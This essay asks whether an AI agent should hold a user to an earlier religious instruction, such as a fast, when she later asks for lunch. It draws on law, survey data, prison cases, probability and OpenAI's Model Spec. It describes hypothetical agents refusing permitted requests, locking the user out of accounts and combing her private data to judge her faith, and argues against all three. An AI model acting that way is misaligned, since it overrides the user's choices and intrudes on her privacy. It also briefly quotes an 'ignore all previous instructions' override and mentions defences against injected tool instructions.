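The section has two gaps. It doesn't require the patient to describe the crisis she fears, because any incapacity triggers it. It also sets no expiry date and requires no review, so a clause she signs at 30 might still apply at 60 if she never changes it.

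Because a person can also use the clause to refuse care, it appears to cover the case Dworkin imagined. A Jehovah's Witness in Vermont could name a fellow believer to refuse blood on his behalf, even if he later begged for it while deranged. In England, his begging could help defeat the refusal, as *Re PW* showed.

### A survey of people with bipolar disorder

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, by Tania Gergel and colleagues, reports what patients think of the idea. In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 1,131 patients and carers completed it. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder whose answers the researchers kept, 77% thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against it.

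The researchers analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave. Among the 463 supporters, 89% described a shift to distorted thinking when they were unwell. One, who already let staff detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Only 13% of supporters mentioned practical benefits, and eight people presented the directives as a way to reduce the risk of suicide. Most supporters apparently wanted decisions to follow their own better judgement, whether or not this kept them safer.

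Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, about half raised problems with drafting or using a directive, such as forgetting to update it after a change of mind. Two in five said their thinking was still valid when they were ill, and the same share said overruling them would be disrespectful or violate their rights. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another had a controlling family and feared a commitment that lasted forever.

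The 77% figure needs some caution. Only 5.6% of recipients completed the questionnaire, and people who like planning ahead may have been keener to respond. Respondents first read that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. They were then asked about respecting a care plan that the person no longer agreed with during an episode, with no mention of force. One opponent seems to have pictured a plan for treatment at home, which is nearly the opposite of agreeing to detention. Still, a third of those who gave reasons had been detained, including 36% of the supporters and 25% of the opponents, so many supporters knew what force involves.

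A survey of opinions can't show whether the directives prevent harm. The German study, published in 2022, was also qualitative. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supports planning ahead but wants to abolish involuntary treatment, which would make self-binding directives unenforceable.

The survey gives little support for enforcing a fast. Some theorists have proposed directives that would apply even if the person could still decide, but most respondents assumed that others would overrule them only after they had lost the ability to decide. An agent that refused a hungry woman's request because of her instruction on Thursday would be following the theorists' proposal.

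### Taking back an agent's authority

Outside medicine, a person who authorises someone to act for her can usually withdraw the authority whenever she likes. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, lists the ways an agent's authority can end. The list, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, includes the principal (the person who gave the authority) telling the agent she is revoking it. Under section 3.10, she can do so even if she promised not to. She may owe the agent compensation for breaking the promise, but he can no longer act for her. If she gave an estate agent six months to sell her house, she could dismiss him after two and pay whatever the contract required.

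An agent's authority can also end without a revocation, if circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the user mentioned that she had left her religion, a human assistant could not safely assume that her Saturday rule still applied, even if she had forgotten about it.

The list of events that end an agent's authority also includes the principal's loss of capacity, and Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances That Terminate Agency Not Coupled With Interest* (2023) has a similar rule. Ordinary authority ends at about the point when Vermont's clause takes effect. People sign documents such as a lasting power of attorney so that their agent's authority continues after they lose capacity.

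The main exception is a power given as security. Ham explains in a blog post on irrevocable agencies that this power looks like an agent's authority, but its holder has it for his own benefit or a third person's, usually to ensure that another duty is performed. For example, a borrower might give her lender the power to sell her car if she stops repaying him. She can't cancel that power by changing her mind. It survives her incapacity, and even her death if the debt survives too. It ends when she has paid, when using it becomes illegal or impossible, or when the person it benefits gives it up.

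An AI agent has lent the user nothing and gains nothing from her fast, so its authority looks like the estate agent's rather than the lender's. A believer might reply that the third person is God, to whom she owes the fast. But a court that accepted this would have to decide when God had given up the power, and secular courts avoid such questions. Aquinas would also have objected, since he thought a vow benefits the person who makes it.

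Under agency law, an agent can also resign. A human assistant who objected strongly to Thursday's instruction could quit rather than fetch the lunch, but he couldn't keep her bank card. An AI agent that only declines to place the order is like the assistant who quits, but locking her out of her delivery account would be like keeping the card. The comparison is loose because that law deals with people and companies, and a court might well treat the software as a tool that she can switch off.

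### Leaving a church

In 1974 Marian Guinn joined the Church of Christ in Collinsville, a small Oklahoma town. Six years later, the elders confronted her about a sexual relationship, which she admitted. They met with her three times over more than a year, once in a laundromat and once in her driveway, and then warned her by letter that the congregation would "withdraw fellowship" unless she repented. She wrote back that she was leaving and asked them not to discuss her private life. The elders answered that nobody could leave, because a member was like someone born into a family. They denounced her before the congregation, which made up about 5% of the town, and sent the details to four other churches.

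Guinn sued, and a jury awarded her damages. In *Guinn v. Church of Christ of Collinsville* (1989), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma treated the elders' actions before and after her withdrawal differently. She had consented to the church's discipline as a member, so the court ordered her claims about that period dismissed. The elders could no longer rely on that consent after her letter, regardless of their doctrine. The court reversed the jury's verdict and sent the case back.

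Other Oklahoma rulings make the same distinction. *Pastor, Church & Law*, published by Church Law & Tax, cites a 1992 decision that civil courts can't review a church's discipline of members who have not withdrawn. Christianity Today reported on a later case about a baptism, in which the state's highest court wrote that a church's protection comes "solely from membership and the consent by the person to be governed".

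In *Guinn*, the court held that a person can give up the right to leave a church only by a knowing and intelligent waiver, and nobody had taught Guinn that leaving was impossible. This leaves room for a church to try to obtain such a waiver in writing.

The Church of Scientology had something close to a law binding a member's later self. Its members signed contracts that sent "any dispute" with the Church to a panel of three Scientologists in good standing. One version described the surrender of the right to sue as "unconditional and irrevocable". Chrissie Carnell Bixler signed that version at least seven times. She and others later told the police that another member had raped them. They alleged that the Church then ran a campaign of surveillance, threats and vandalism against them, which the Church denies. When they sued, a trial judge sent them to the Church's arbitrators.

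In *Bixler v. Superior Court* (2022), the California Court of Appeal reversed that order. It relied on a 1996 case about a woman who had converted to Judaism before her wedding and promised in writing to raise her children as Jews. After the divorce she returned to Christianity and took her child to church. Her former husband could not enforce the promise, because she could not bargain away her right to change her religion. The Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to the contracts. It said the Constitution does not allow a religion to make permanent submission to its tribunals a condition of joining, because members would then give up their right to leave.

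The ruling covers only wrongs that the Church allegedly committed after the members had left, and only claims that a court can decide without judging religious doctrine. The judges didn't decide whether anyone could validly waive the right to leave, because the contracts didn't mention that right. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court allows Scientology lawsuit to proceed in civil court* (2022) reports that California's highest court declined to review the case. The opinion is unpublished, so other California courts generally can't rely on it.

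An article in Canopy Forum calls the court's approach "thrice wrong", partly because it conflicts with federal law. The Church argued that no American court had ever released people from religious arbitration because they had changed their minds about the religion. Other arbitration clauses outlast the contracts they belong to, so it is fair to ask why a church's should lapse. The Church cited a case in which a dismissed doctor had to arbitrate his complaint that his former employer had lied to his patients about why he left. The court answered that the doctor's claims stemmed from his employment contract, while the former members' claims stemmed from their reports to the police. Another plaintiff, who had never joined the Church, alleged similar harassment.

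### A promise to grant a religious divorce

In 1980 Stephanie Bruker and Jason Marcovitz, a Jewish couple in Quebec, negotiated a divorce settlement through their lawyers. It covered custody and financial support, and it committed them to go before the rabbinical authorities for a *get*, a Jewish religious divorce, as soon as the civil court granted the divorce. Marcovitz then refused to give the *get* for 15 years. Bruker was 31 when the divorce proceedings began and almost 47 when he gave it, the day before a court was due to hear his request to cancel his child support. In the meantime she could not remarry under Jewish law, which would also have treated any children of a civil remarriage as illegitimate.

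The trial judge awarded her $47,500, made up of $2,500 for each year of delay and $10,000 for losing the chance to have children who would be legitimate under Jewish law. An appeal court reversed the award because it considered the promise religious and therefore only a moral duty. In *Bruker v. Marcovitz* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada restored the award by seven votes to two.

The majority held that people can turn a moral duty into a legal one by contract, and that this promise was part of an exchange both sides meant to be binding. It also held that the harm to Bruker, and to the public interest in equality and free choice in marriage, outweighed any limit that paying damages might place on Marcovitz's religious freedom. The two dissenting judges replied that Canadian law had always left her free to remarry and that only religious rules stood in her way. In their view, a court should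 not penalise someone for failing to perform a religious act.

The clearest difference from *Guinn* and *Bixler* is that another person, Bruker, was depending on the promise. She had given up claims in the settlement, and only Marcovitz could free her to remarry in her religion. The former husband in the 1996 California case also had a written promise, but he lost. Enforcing it would have restricted for years how a mother shared her new religion with her child, whereas Marcovitz had to do only one thing and had not left Judaism. The courts were also in different countries, so their rulings need not be consistent.

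Even in Bruker's case, the court enforced the promise only by awarding money. She never asked it to order Marcovitz to appear before the rabbis. If the user had promised her husband to fast in return for something he did, the case might at most help him claim compensation. It would not support locking her out of her delivery account.

### Conditions for holding someone to an earlier choice

These laws suggest several conditions an arrangement should meet before anyone enforces it over the person's objection, and the user's instruction meets only some of them.

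| Condition | Where it comes from | The user's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| She understood the arrangement when she made it | Vermont's clinician and explainer | Probably, but nobody checked |
| Nobody pressured her | Vermont's explainer | Unknown unless the agent asked |
| It says what it covers | Vermont's list of treatments | Yes: food orders and work tools |
| It says that it applies even if she objects | Vermont's explicit statement | No |
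| A named person has agreed to enforce it and can decide not to | Vermont's representative | No: she named only software |
| It ends or comes up for review | The survey's worry about outdated directives; Vermont's section requires neither | Yes: it ends on Friday night for the fast and Saturday night for the Sabbath |
| She can no longer decide for herself, and independent people confirm it | Vermont's two clinicians | No: she is only hungry |
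| If she can still decide, someone else has a stake in the promise | Powers given as security; *Bruker* | No |
| She remains free to leave the religion | *Guinn* and *Bixler* | Only if the agent stops when she leaves |

She could fix some of this on Thursday by writing that the rule applies even if she begs, asking a friend to take responsibility for it, and having someone independent explain what she was agreeing to. But at 3 p.m. on Friday she would still be able to decide for herself, and even in Vermont her decision would then override her representative's.

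Vermont requires these safeguards because its clause can lead to forced treatment. A user who asks her agent for a reminder or a ten-minute delay doesn't need a clinician or lawyer, because she can still eat lunch. The safeguards matter much more if the agent blocks every way of ordering food until nightfall.

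## Telling a lapse from a change of belief

A user who writes "Forget the fast, order me lunch" at 3 p.m. on Friday may be a hungry believer who wants today's fast to be over, or she may have stopped believing that God wants her to fast. Believers say such things loosely, but a woman who has left her religion can mean the same words literally. The Vinaya could separate wavering from leaving because a monk who wanted to leave knew he had to say so, but nobody has told the user that her wording matters.

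Eating lunch on a fast day is also weak evidence of a change of belief, because people who believe in a demanding rule still break it now and then. A woman who still believes in her weekly Friday fast might keep it 48 times out of 50. On the two Fridays she broke it, she would probably sound much like someone who was leaving the faith.

### How courts have treated broken observance

American courts have faced this problem in cases about prisons, which provide special meals for religious fasts and diets and then find that some prisoners who asked for them also eat the ordinary food. Under a federal law passed in 2000, a state prison that substantially burdens a prisoner's religious exercise must show that it has a compelling reason and is using the least restrictive way to achieve its aim.

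*Lovelace v. Lee* (Michael, 2006) describes a strict rule at a Virginia prison, Keen Mountain Correctional Center. In 2002 the prison kept a list of Muslims fasting for Ramadan and served them meals before dawn and after sunset. If staff saw a prisoner on the list taking a daytime meal, the prison removed him, and he lost both the special meals and the group prayers. The prison had also cancelled his group's usual weekly services for the month.

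Leroy Lovelace, a member of the Nation of Islam, spoke for its members in dealings with the staff. About six days into the fast, he complained at breakfast that the milk was out of date. That evening the staff refused him dinner, because the officer on duty in the kitchen that morning had reported seeing him take a lunch tray. Lovelace said he had not left his housing unit at lunchtime. He offered as many as twenty witnesses and asked officials to watch the security tapes, but they did not pursue either. The warden rejected his complaint on the last day of Ramadan, by which time he had missed 24 of its 30 days. More than nine months later, after Lovelace had sued, the officer admitted that he had mistaken another prisoner for him.

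Two of the three appeal judges also objected to the rule itself. A prisoner might really eat lunch during Ramadan and still sincerely want to pray with the others, so officials could not assume that insincerity about one practice meant insincerity about the rest. The third judge, Wilkinson, replied that breaking the fast "suggests a lack of genuine interest in any Ramadan activity". A broken fast is some evidence of that, but "any" goes too far, because many people who skip the hardest part of a religion still value the company and the prayers.

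Lovelace's victory was limited. Prison Legal News' *Fourth Circuit Finds Virginia Prisoners Religious Exercise Claim Meritorious* reports that in August 2007 the lower court upheld the "one strike" policy of removing prisoners from the special meal schedule. The court left one complaint open until the authorities proved that staff now had to positively identify an accused prisoner. The prison later changed its Ramadan policy even though the court had upheld the "one strike" rule.

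An agent could easily repeat the prison's mistake. If the user eats lunch on Friday and the agent concludes that she no longer cares about Saturday's rule either, it will show her work email on Saturday even though she still wants to keep the Sabbath. It could also make the officer's mistake if her teenage son sent the message about lunch from the family account.

In *Reed v. Faulkner* (Posner, 1988), another appeal court considered how much a broken rule reveals about someone's beliefs. Homer Reed, a Rastafarian in an Indiana prison, objected when officials made him cut his dreadlocks. His faith forbids eating meat and shaving or combing the hair. The trial judge doubted that Reed was sincere because witnesses had seen him eat meat, his beard seemed too short for a man who never shaved, and his hair looked combed. The prison doctor testified that an unshaven beard would have grown as long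 as his hair, but Posner wrote that the court had never heard of such a law of nature.

Posner held that backsliding is relevant to whether someone is sincere but doesn't settle it. Some religions make unrealistic demands, he wrote, and others cater to people with weak wills. If officials took away the religious rights of every prisoner who lapsed, guards and fellow inmates would become "religious police". He sent the case back because he couldn't tell whether the trial judge had treated Reed's eating meat as evidence of insincerity or as conclusive proof of it, though he suspected that Reed's challenge to the haircut rule might prove weak.

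He also explained that prisons have special reason to be suspicious, because an inmate may adopt a religion just to pester the staff with demands. The user has no such motive, since she gets no better food by pretending to her agent that she believes. The agent therefore has less reason than a guard to take a broken fast as a sign of hypocrisy.

Brady's *Religious Sincerity and Imperfection* (2011) illustrates the difficulty with two invented prisoners, Saul and Ananias. Both join the same church and sign up for its month-long fast from meat, eggs and dairy. Saul is devout. He trades his meal for prime rib, regrets it at once and goes to his religious leader, who tells him he can be forgiven if he keeps the rest of the fast. Ananias joined for the company, has attended one service and eats meat throughout. The prison removes both men from the fast. An officer who sees only two men eating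 beef can't tell them apart, because everything that distinguishes them happened before or after the meal.

American appeal courts disagree about what prisons may do after a prisoner breaks a religious rule. The Seventh Circuit let a federal prison suspend James Daly's kosher meals after guards had seen him eat other food three times, reasoning that he had turned the kosher meals down himself. The Eighth Circuit took a similar view of Keith Brown-El, who ate a daytime meal in the infirmary during Ramadan after a fight with a guard. He claimed that his religion excused the injured from fasting, which would mean he had broken no rule, but he offered no evidence. The Sixth Circuit leaned towards the *Lovelace* majority.

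Brady thinks that judges should first decide whether the prisoner sincerely believes now, and that both sides are asking the wrong question. He relies on two Supreme Court cases about unemployment benefits. Eddie Thomas quit his job when his employer moved him to making tank parts, although the steel he had worked on earlier probably went into weapons too. Paula Hobbie had worked at a jewellery store for more than two years when she became a Seventh-day Adventist and refused to work on Saturdays. Both won their cases. The Court did not count Thomas's earlier inconsistency against him, and it decided that the timing of Hobbie's conversion did not matter.

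Hobbie's case is more useful here because she really had changed her belief. Her earlier willingness to work on Saturdays did not count against her when she started keeping the Sabbath. It would be odd if people's earlier practice counted against them when they give up a day of rest but not when they take one up.

### The belief that counts is the present one

Canada's Supreme Court stated the same principle more directly in *Syndicat Northcrest v. Amselem* (2004). Chan's *The Duelling Narratives of Religious Freedom* recounts the dispute. In 1996 Moïse Amselem built a succah, a temporary hut for the Jewish festival of Succot, on the balcony of his Montreal apartment. When he bought the apartment, he had signed a declaration of co-ownership whose bylaws banned building on balconies. The owners' association asked him to take the hut down and the next year suggested a shared one in the garden.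 He and other Orthodox residents insisted on their own, and the association went to court.

Quebec's Court of Appeal held that the residents had waived their religious freedom by signing the declaration. The Supreme Court found for them by five votes to four. The majority said a judge should inquire only minimally into sincerity, to ensure that the belief a person asserts now is honest. The residents didn't have to show that Judaism required a hut on each balcony. A person's different beliefs in the past couldn't defeat a claim either, because religious belief is "fluid". Department of Justice Canada's *Section 2(a)* summarises the present test as sincerity at the time of the interference, not the strength of the belief or its absolute consistency over the years. Judges may still ask whether the person is a credible witness and whether the belief fits her other current practices.

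*Amselem* also involved an earlier commitment and a later wish, but there the commitment was a secular contract and the later wish was religious. Ian Binnie, one of the dissenting judges, accepted that religious freedom covered the huts but gave more weight to the contract that the residents had voluntarily signed. Even he would find less to enforce in the user's case, because she signed nothing with her neighbours on Thursday. On the majority's approach, Thursday's instruction is evidence of what she believed that day, and somewhat weaker evidence of what she believes at 3 p.m. on Friday.

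The prisoners and the Montreal residents wanted to practise their religion, and the courts had to decide whether they believed. An agent's user, however, wants to stop following a religious rule, at least for one meal. A prisoner loses his special meals if a court wrongly finds him insincere, whereas an agent that wrongly decides that a former believer still believes will keep applying a religion's rules to someone who has left it.

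### When belief and practice change at different times

The convert in *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* clearly showed her change of belief by joining another religion. Many people change more gradually, and their behavior may change years after their beliefs do. *When Rabbis Lose Faith* collects the stories of twelve rabbis who stopped believing in God. It builds on Daniel Dennett and Linda LaScola's interviews with Christian clergy who had also lost their belief. For many of the clergy, the interview was their first chance to talk about it. Some found the loss distressing, and others found it liberating.

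If clergy can keep leading a congregation after they stop believing, an ordinary member can keep fasting. Clergy are unusual in that their income and housing may depend on what they profess, but a parent with children at a religious school has similar reasons to carry on. An agent could therefore see a user keep every fast for two years and not realize that she stopped believing during the first year. Nor would an anguished message show that she still believes, since she may be losing her faith and hate it.

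Partial observance creates the opposite problem. A woman may light candles on Friday, eat with her family and do no work on Saturday, yet text her sister in the afternoon. She may have done this for years and think of herself as keeping the Sabbath. According to Yitzhak Amit, many haredim own a kosher phone for show and a smartphone for use, and they too may believe most of what their community teaches. An agent that judges these users against the full rules would count each text and each website as a step towards leaving religious life, even though their beliefs and habits haven't changed. A departure from the user's own habits could be a sign of doubt, but the new habit may just suit her better.

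### Signs an agent could observe

An agent that can't read belief from one meal can look at what surrounds it. Several things are worth noticing:

| What the agent could notice | Suggests a lapse | Suggests a change of belief |
|---|---|---|
| What she asks for | Lunch today | The end of the rule |
| Next Friday's fast | She still plans to keep it | She doesn't plan to keep it |
| Her reason | Hunger, tiredness or boredom | She no longer thinks God asks this of her |
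| Her view after sunset | She is sorry, or glad that she held out | She still wants the rule gone |
| Her other practices | Much as before | Several have stopped over some months |

The wording of a request may not show whether a user has lapsed or stopped believing. "Just today" implies that there will be another fast, unlike "delete this rule", but an irritated believer may demand deletion at 3 p.m. and regret it by evening. Someone who has quietly stopped believing may ask only for lunch because she doesn't want to discuss her faith with software, or because her husband can read the account's history.

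Her plans for next Friday are more informative, because she is not yet tempted by that day's lunch. In the present-bias model, a believer who gives in today still wants to fast next week, whereas a woman who no longer believes does not. Real people don't always fit the model. Hunger affects how people imagine the future, so a hungry believer may swear that she will never fast again. A woman who no longer believes may also plan to fast next week because her family does, which would make her look like a believer.

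The reason she gives seems the most direct evidence. "I'm starving and this is miserable" suggests a lapse, while "I don't think God cares what I eat" suggests a change of belief. Marquette University Law School's *Accommodation of Prisoners With Idiosyncratic Religious Beliefs* (2011) reproduces a passage in which a court lets prisons check that a prisoner's request for a special diet reflects sincere religious belief and not a liking for how the food tastes. An agent would apply the same distinction to a request to stop following a rule.

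People give the reason that is easiest to say, so a user who has stopped believing may say only that she is hungry, because the truth could start a conversation she has avoided for a year. But a believer who is hungry may briefly decide that God doesn't mind if she eats this Friday. If the user mentions a headache or dizziness, the agent should consider illness before it considers her faith.

If she still wants the rule removed after sunset, when she has eaten, hunger can't be the reason. This may be the best evidence of a change of belief, but it comes too late for the decision about lunch. For the Sabbath rule, the agent would have to wait until Sunday. The agent can still wait before deciding what happens to future fasts, unlike the judge in *Re PW*, who had to rule overnight.

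Regret over breaking a religious rule doesn't always mean that the person still believes in it. Saul's regret over the prime rib showed that he still believed, partly because he acted on it by going to his religious leader. But someone who has left a religion may also feel guilty the first time she breaks its rules, out of habit or because she is thinking of her parents. If she tells the agent on Friday evening, "I feel awful about lunch," the agent would be rash to reply that it will hold her to the rules more firmly next week.

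An agent could still look at the user's other practices. According to guidance from the ACLU of Delaware, a civil liberties organisation, courts sometimes consider how long someone has held a belief and how consistently she has followed it. In one case, an appeal court upheld a finding that a prisoner was insincere. He had gone to five services in a year and had not named a spiritual adviser to visit him. An agent with access to the user's calendar and bank account could collect far more evidence. It might see that she has cancelled her synagogue membership, books tennis on Saturday mornings and no longer buys kosher meat.

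Each of these has other explanations. She may have joined a cheaper synagogue or become a vegetarian, and a new baby can keep a family from attending for a year. The rabbis who lost their faith would show no change. To check for this sign, the agent must also go through her private life, whereas for the others it only has to listen to what she tells it.

### An example with invented figures

The following example uses probability and invented figures to show how much evidence such signs provide together. Suppose users send 10,000 requests to break a fast, excluding those due to illness or unforeseen circumstances. In 200 of them (2%), the user has changed her belief, and the other 9,800 are lapses.

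The message "Order me lunch" alone hardly helps tell a lapse from a change of belief, since people send it in both cases. Even if someone who had changed her belief were twice as likely to send it, the probability that she had changed her belief would rise only from 2% to about 4%.

Now suppose the user writes, "I don't believe in any of this any more." If half of the people who have changed their belief would write that, but only 1 in 100 of those having a lapse, it would come from 100 of the 200 people whose belief has changed and 98 of the 9,800 having a lapse. About 51% of the people who write it (100 of 198) have therefore changed their belief. Someone whose belief has changed is 50 times likelier to write the sentence, but lapses were 49 times as common to begin with, so the agent's best guess would still be wrong about half the time.

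On Tuesday, after a good lunch, the user removes the remaining fasts from her calendar. Suppose 80% of the people who have changed their belief would do this, but only 8% of the others. That leaves 80 of the 100 who have changed their belief and about 8 of the 98 who haven't, so the probability that she has changed hers is now about 91%.

The same calculation is quicker in odds, which compare the number of cases on each side. The agent multiplies the starting odds by how many times likelier each sign is after a change of belief:

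- At the start, the odds of a change of belief are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49.
- After the statement, they are 1 × 50 to 49, or 50 to 49, which is about 51%.
- After Tuesday, they are 50 × 10 to 49, or 500 to 49, which is about 91%.

The last step works only if the signs are independent, meaning that a believer who made the angry statement is no more likely than any other believer to clear her calendar. Tuesday's lunch makes that fairly plausible. It would be less plausible if she had instead added "and cancel next week's as well" two minutes after the statement, because a believer angry enough to write the first message may easily write the second. If 40% of the 98 believers did so, about 39 would remain alongside the 80, and the probability would reach only 67%.

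Repeated breaches need the same care. If a broken fast is twice as likely after a change of belief, an agent that treated five broken Fridays as independent would multiply the odds of such a change by 32 and put its probability at about 40%. But a believer who has just started a Friday shift in a warehouse may break all five fasts for that one reason, in which case the five together are little more evidence of a change of belief than one would be.

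The result also depends on the starting figure. If 10% of requests followed a change of belief, the statement alone would raise the probability of such a change to about 85%. Nobody seems to have counted these requests, and surveys of religious switching cannot supply the figure, because they measure how many people change religion over a lifetime, not how many of the people who ask to break a rule have done so. An agent should therefore distrust any exact probability it calculates. It can more safely conclude that one strong statement may leave real doubt, and that a calm repetition a few days later can remove most of it.

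### Privacy, mixed motives and the way out

An agent could better estimate whether a user has lapsed or changed her beliefs by learning more about her, but the intrusion this involves is a strong reason not to try. It would read her emails to the rabbi, note which donations had stopped, and perhaps see that she had searched at midnight for how to tell her parents. In effect, it would keep tracking whether she believed in God, even though she may not have told her husband that her beliefs had changed, or admitted it to herself.

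Other people might also get hold of that score. The pastor who confronted a woman over a Wikipedia article about atheism knew only which page she had opened. In some countries, leaving Islam is a crime. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally bars organisations from processing data that reveal a person's religious beliefs unless that person explicitly consents or another listed exception applies. Permission to order groceries and manage a calendar does not amount to explicit consent to such processing.

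The Canadian majority in *Amselem* discouraged even judges from studying a claimant's past practices closely, and Department of Justice Canada notes that expert evidence on sincerity is not appropriate. An agent can show the same restraint by using only what the user tells it about the rule. It loses little by doing so. In the invented example, one sentence she wrote to the agent and one change she made to her own calendar raised the probability from 2% to 91%.

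A deeper problem is that the calculation treats every user as either lapsing or having changed her belief. People often feel doubt and appetite together, and hunger may be what finally makes a woman say that the fast seems pointless. She may have stopped believing that God commanded this fast but still believe in God. She may believe while she is at synagogue and doubt while she is at the office. Posner asked who could say "at what precise point orthodoxy becomes apostasy" in a religion without a hierarchy. That point is at least as hard to find within one person, so there may be no definite answer to whether she has changed her belief, even when the calculation gives a 91% probability that she has.

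The user can usually say whether she wants the agent to keep applying the rule, even if she has no idea what she will believe in a year. Someone whose beliefs are slowly changing could say, "Leave it off for now," without declaring herself a believer or an unbeliever.

An agent that insisted on proof of disbelief would make it harder for someone to leave a religion. In 2010, officials at another Virginia prison demanded proof of belief, requiring prisoners who wanted Ramadan meals to show religious items such as a Quran or a prayer rug. A prisoner named Wall explained that his had been lost, and staff took him off the meal list. Prison Legal News reports that the appeal court found this unconstitutional in 2014 because the officials had relied on "a narrow set of parameters" and ignored obvious signs that he was sincere.

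Proof of disbelief would be harder still to produce. A prayer rug is at least some evidence of faith, but no comparable object shows a lack of it. The agent could only ask the user to renounce her religion in writing, possibly before she had told her family. Canadian law recognises a similar harm. According to the Department of Justice, a religious requirement that allows people to opt out can still infringe their freedom if asking to do so forces them, in effect, to make a religious statement. That law restrains governments, not a private agent that someone chose for herself, but the user would face the same choice between disclosing her beliefs and submitting to the rule.

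Even a fair investigation can do harm if it takes too long. Lovelace filed emergency grievances within hours, but the warden did not answer until Ramadan was ending. If an agent collects evidence about a user's faith until sunset, it has made her fast, whatever it concludes.

Even if the agent is right that the woman still believes, is having a bad afternoon and will be sorry tonight, predicting her regret gives it no authority over her choice, as with Dworkin's competent Jehovah's Witness. Posner worried about guards who took religious rights away from prisoners for backsliding. An agent that refused food to a competent woman because it had correctly identified her as a believer would be enforcing her religion more literally than those guards did.

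Whether she lapsed or stopped believing matters more for what the agent does after lunch. If she still believes, she may want the agent to keep next Friday's fast in the calendar, apply Saturday's rule on time and remind her to make up the missed day. If she has left the religion, all of these will be unwelcome, and she may have to explain herself every week until the agent stops.

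## What AI systems now do when a user's instructions conflict over time

When a user gives an agent a rule on Thursday and asks it to break that rule at 3 p.m. on Friday, the agent's answer depends partly on whether the model still receives Thursday's instruction. It also depends on rules set by the model's developer. Most agents run on a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and both companies publish how they want their models to treat instructions.

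### OpenAI's rule for two messages from the same user

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. The highest is root, which covers fixed rules that nobody can override in a conversation. The lower levels are, in order, system rules, which OpenAI can vary between products; instructions from the developer who built the application; the user's instructions; and guidelines that context alone can override. A later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level if it contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant.

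Thursday's instruction and Friday's request both come from the user, so on the plain wording the model should order lunch. But the request contradicts only part of what she said on Thursday. If the model can't tell whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants it to assume the earlier context still matters if plausible, taking into account how much time has passed. An agent that followed this guidance would order the sandwich and still apply Saturday's rule about work tools. The Virginia prison's "one strike" policy did not separate one breach from the rest of the observance in Lovelace's case.

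An instruction about how to treat later instructions is harder to handle. Someone who starts a quiz may tell the model not to reveal an answer even if she asks for it. If she then asks, the model could reasonably refuse, because refusing is part of the game and OpenAI also requires the model to consider the intent behind an instruction. "Don't order lunch, even if I tell you I've changed my mind" is the same kind of instruction. If the user later asks for lunch, her request conflicts with her earlier intention. But a quiz player who says "I'm done, just tell me" has ended the game, and a hungry user who says she means it has arguably withdrawn her earlier instruction.

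The answer changes if the rule has developer authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets the model up as a maths tutor that gives hints but never full solutions. The student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, but the model should keep giving hints. A company could build a fasting app the same way, by copying each user's rule into the developer's instructions. Her request at 3 p.m. would then rank below her rule, and the model should decline it.

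A user who builds her own agent is both developer and user, so she could set a religious rule that the agent would refuse to break when she asked in the chat. The rule would still be a soft lock, because she could delete it in the settings. If a church ran the app, she might not have access to those settings.

OpenAI trains its models to prioritize instructions by source, in the order system, developer, user and tool, where a tool is a program the model calls, such as a web search. *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026) traces the idea to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues. It reports that training on conflicts between these sources also made a model better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. A ranking by source can't settle a conflict between two messages from the same user, so the model has to go by their timing and meaning.

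### Objecting, enforcing and staying within scope

OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision. It also bars models from making themselves enforcers of law or morality. Both rules allow a model to remind the user about the fast, but a model would break the second if it refused to help with lunch because it had concluded that God requires the fast.

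OpenAI's rules on agents provide the best support for Thursday's instruction. Under these rules, an agent and its user should agree on a scope, meaning what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must ask. The agent must then stay within that scope, even if exceeding it would be better for the user, until the original user or developer explicitly updates it. "Place no food orders on Friday" can naturally be read as such a limit. If the agent noticed at noon that she had complained to a friend about being hungry, it could not order soup on its own initiative.

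Whether "Please order lunch" counts as an explicit update is debatable. She has asked for what she ruled out, but she hasn't mentioned the rule and may have forgotten it. OpenAI tells models to ask for confirmation before a costly action if the user may have made a mistake, though it also warns against trivial questions, because people who have to confirm everything start confirming without reading. Because the original user must approve the change, a message from her teenage son on the family account does not update the scope.

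An agent with permission to decline food orders would still need her agreement before changing her passwords or cancelling a meal she bought herself. OpenAI also prefers actions that are easy to reverse. Every scope should include a time after which the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. Once that time passed, the agent would stop any active blocking, but it wouldn't order her lunch either.

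### The chocolate cake and the cupcakes

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI now organises the document around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI distinguishes from following instructions literally. The blogger thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

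Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a new example that closely resembles the fast. A user asks ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, then later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask one simple question and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the same user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it should not ask anything.

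Under this approach, the model would ask one question on Friday before the user's own lunch and none before the meal for the neighbour's six-year-old. The word "exception" also suggests that the rule still applies, so the model should ask again the next time the user wants a dessert.

The comparison is weaker in one respect. The person who orders the fondant wanted protection from impulse, and a question provides it, because someone who stops to answer and still wants the cake is no longer acting purely on impulse. But a considered lunch breaks a fast just as much as an impulsive one. If the user meant "hold me to this whatever I say", one question gives her less than she wanted, though it may be all the agent has authority to give.

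The example also concerns a single order, whereas a woman who has left her religion wants the rule itself to end.

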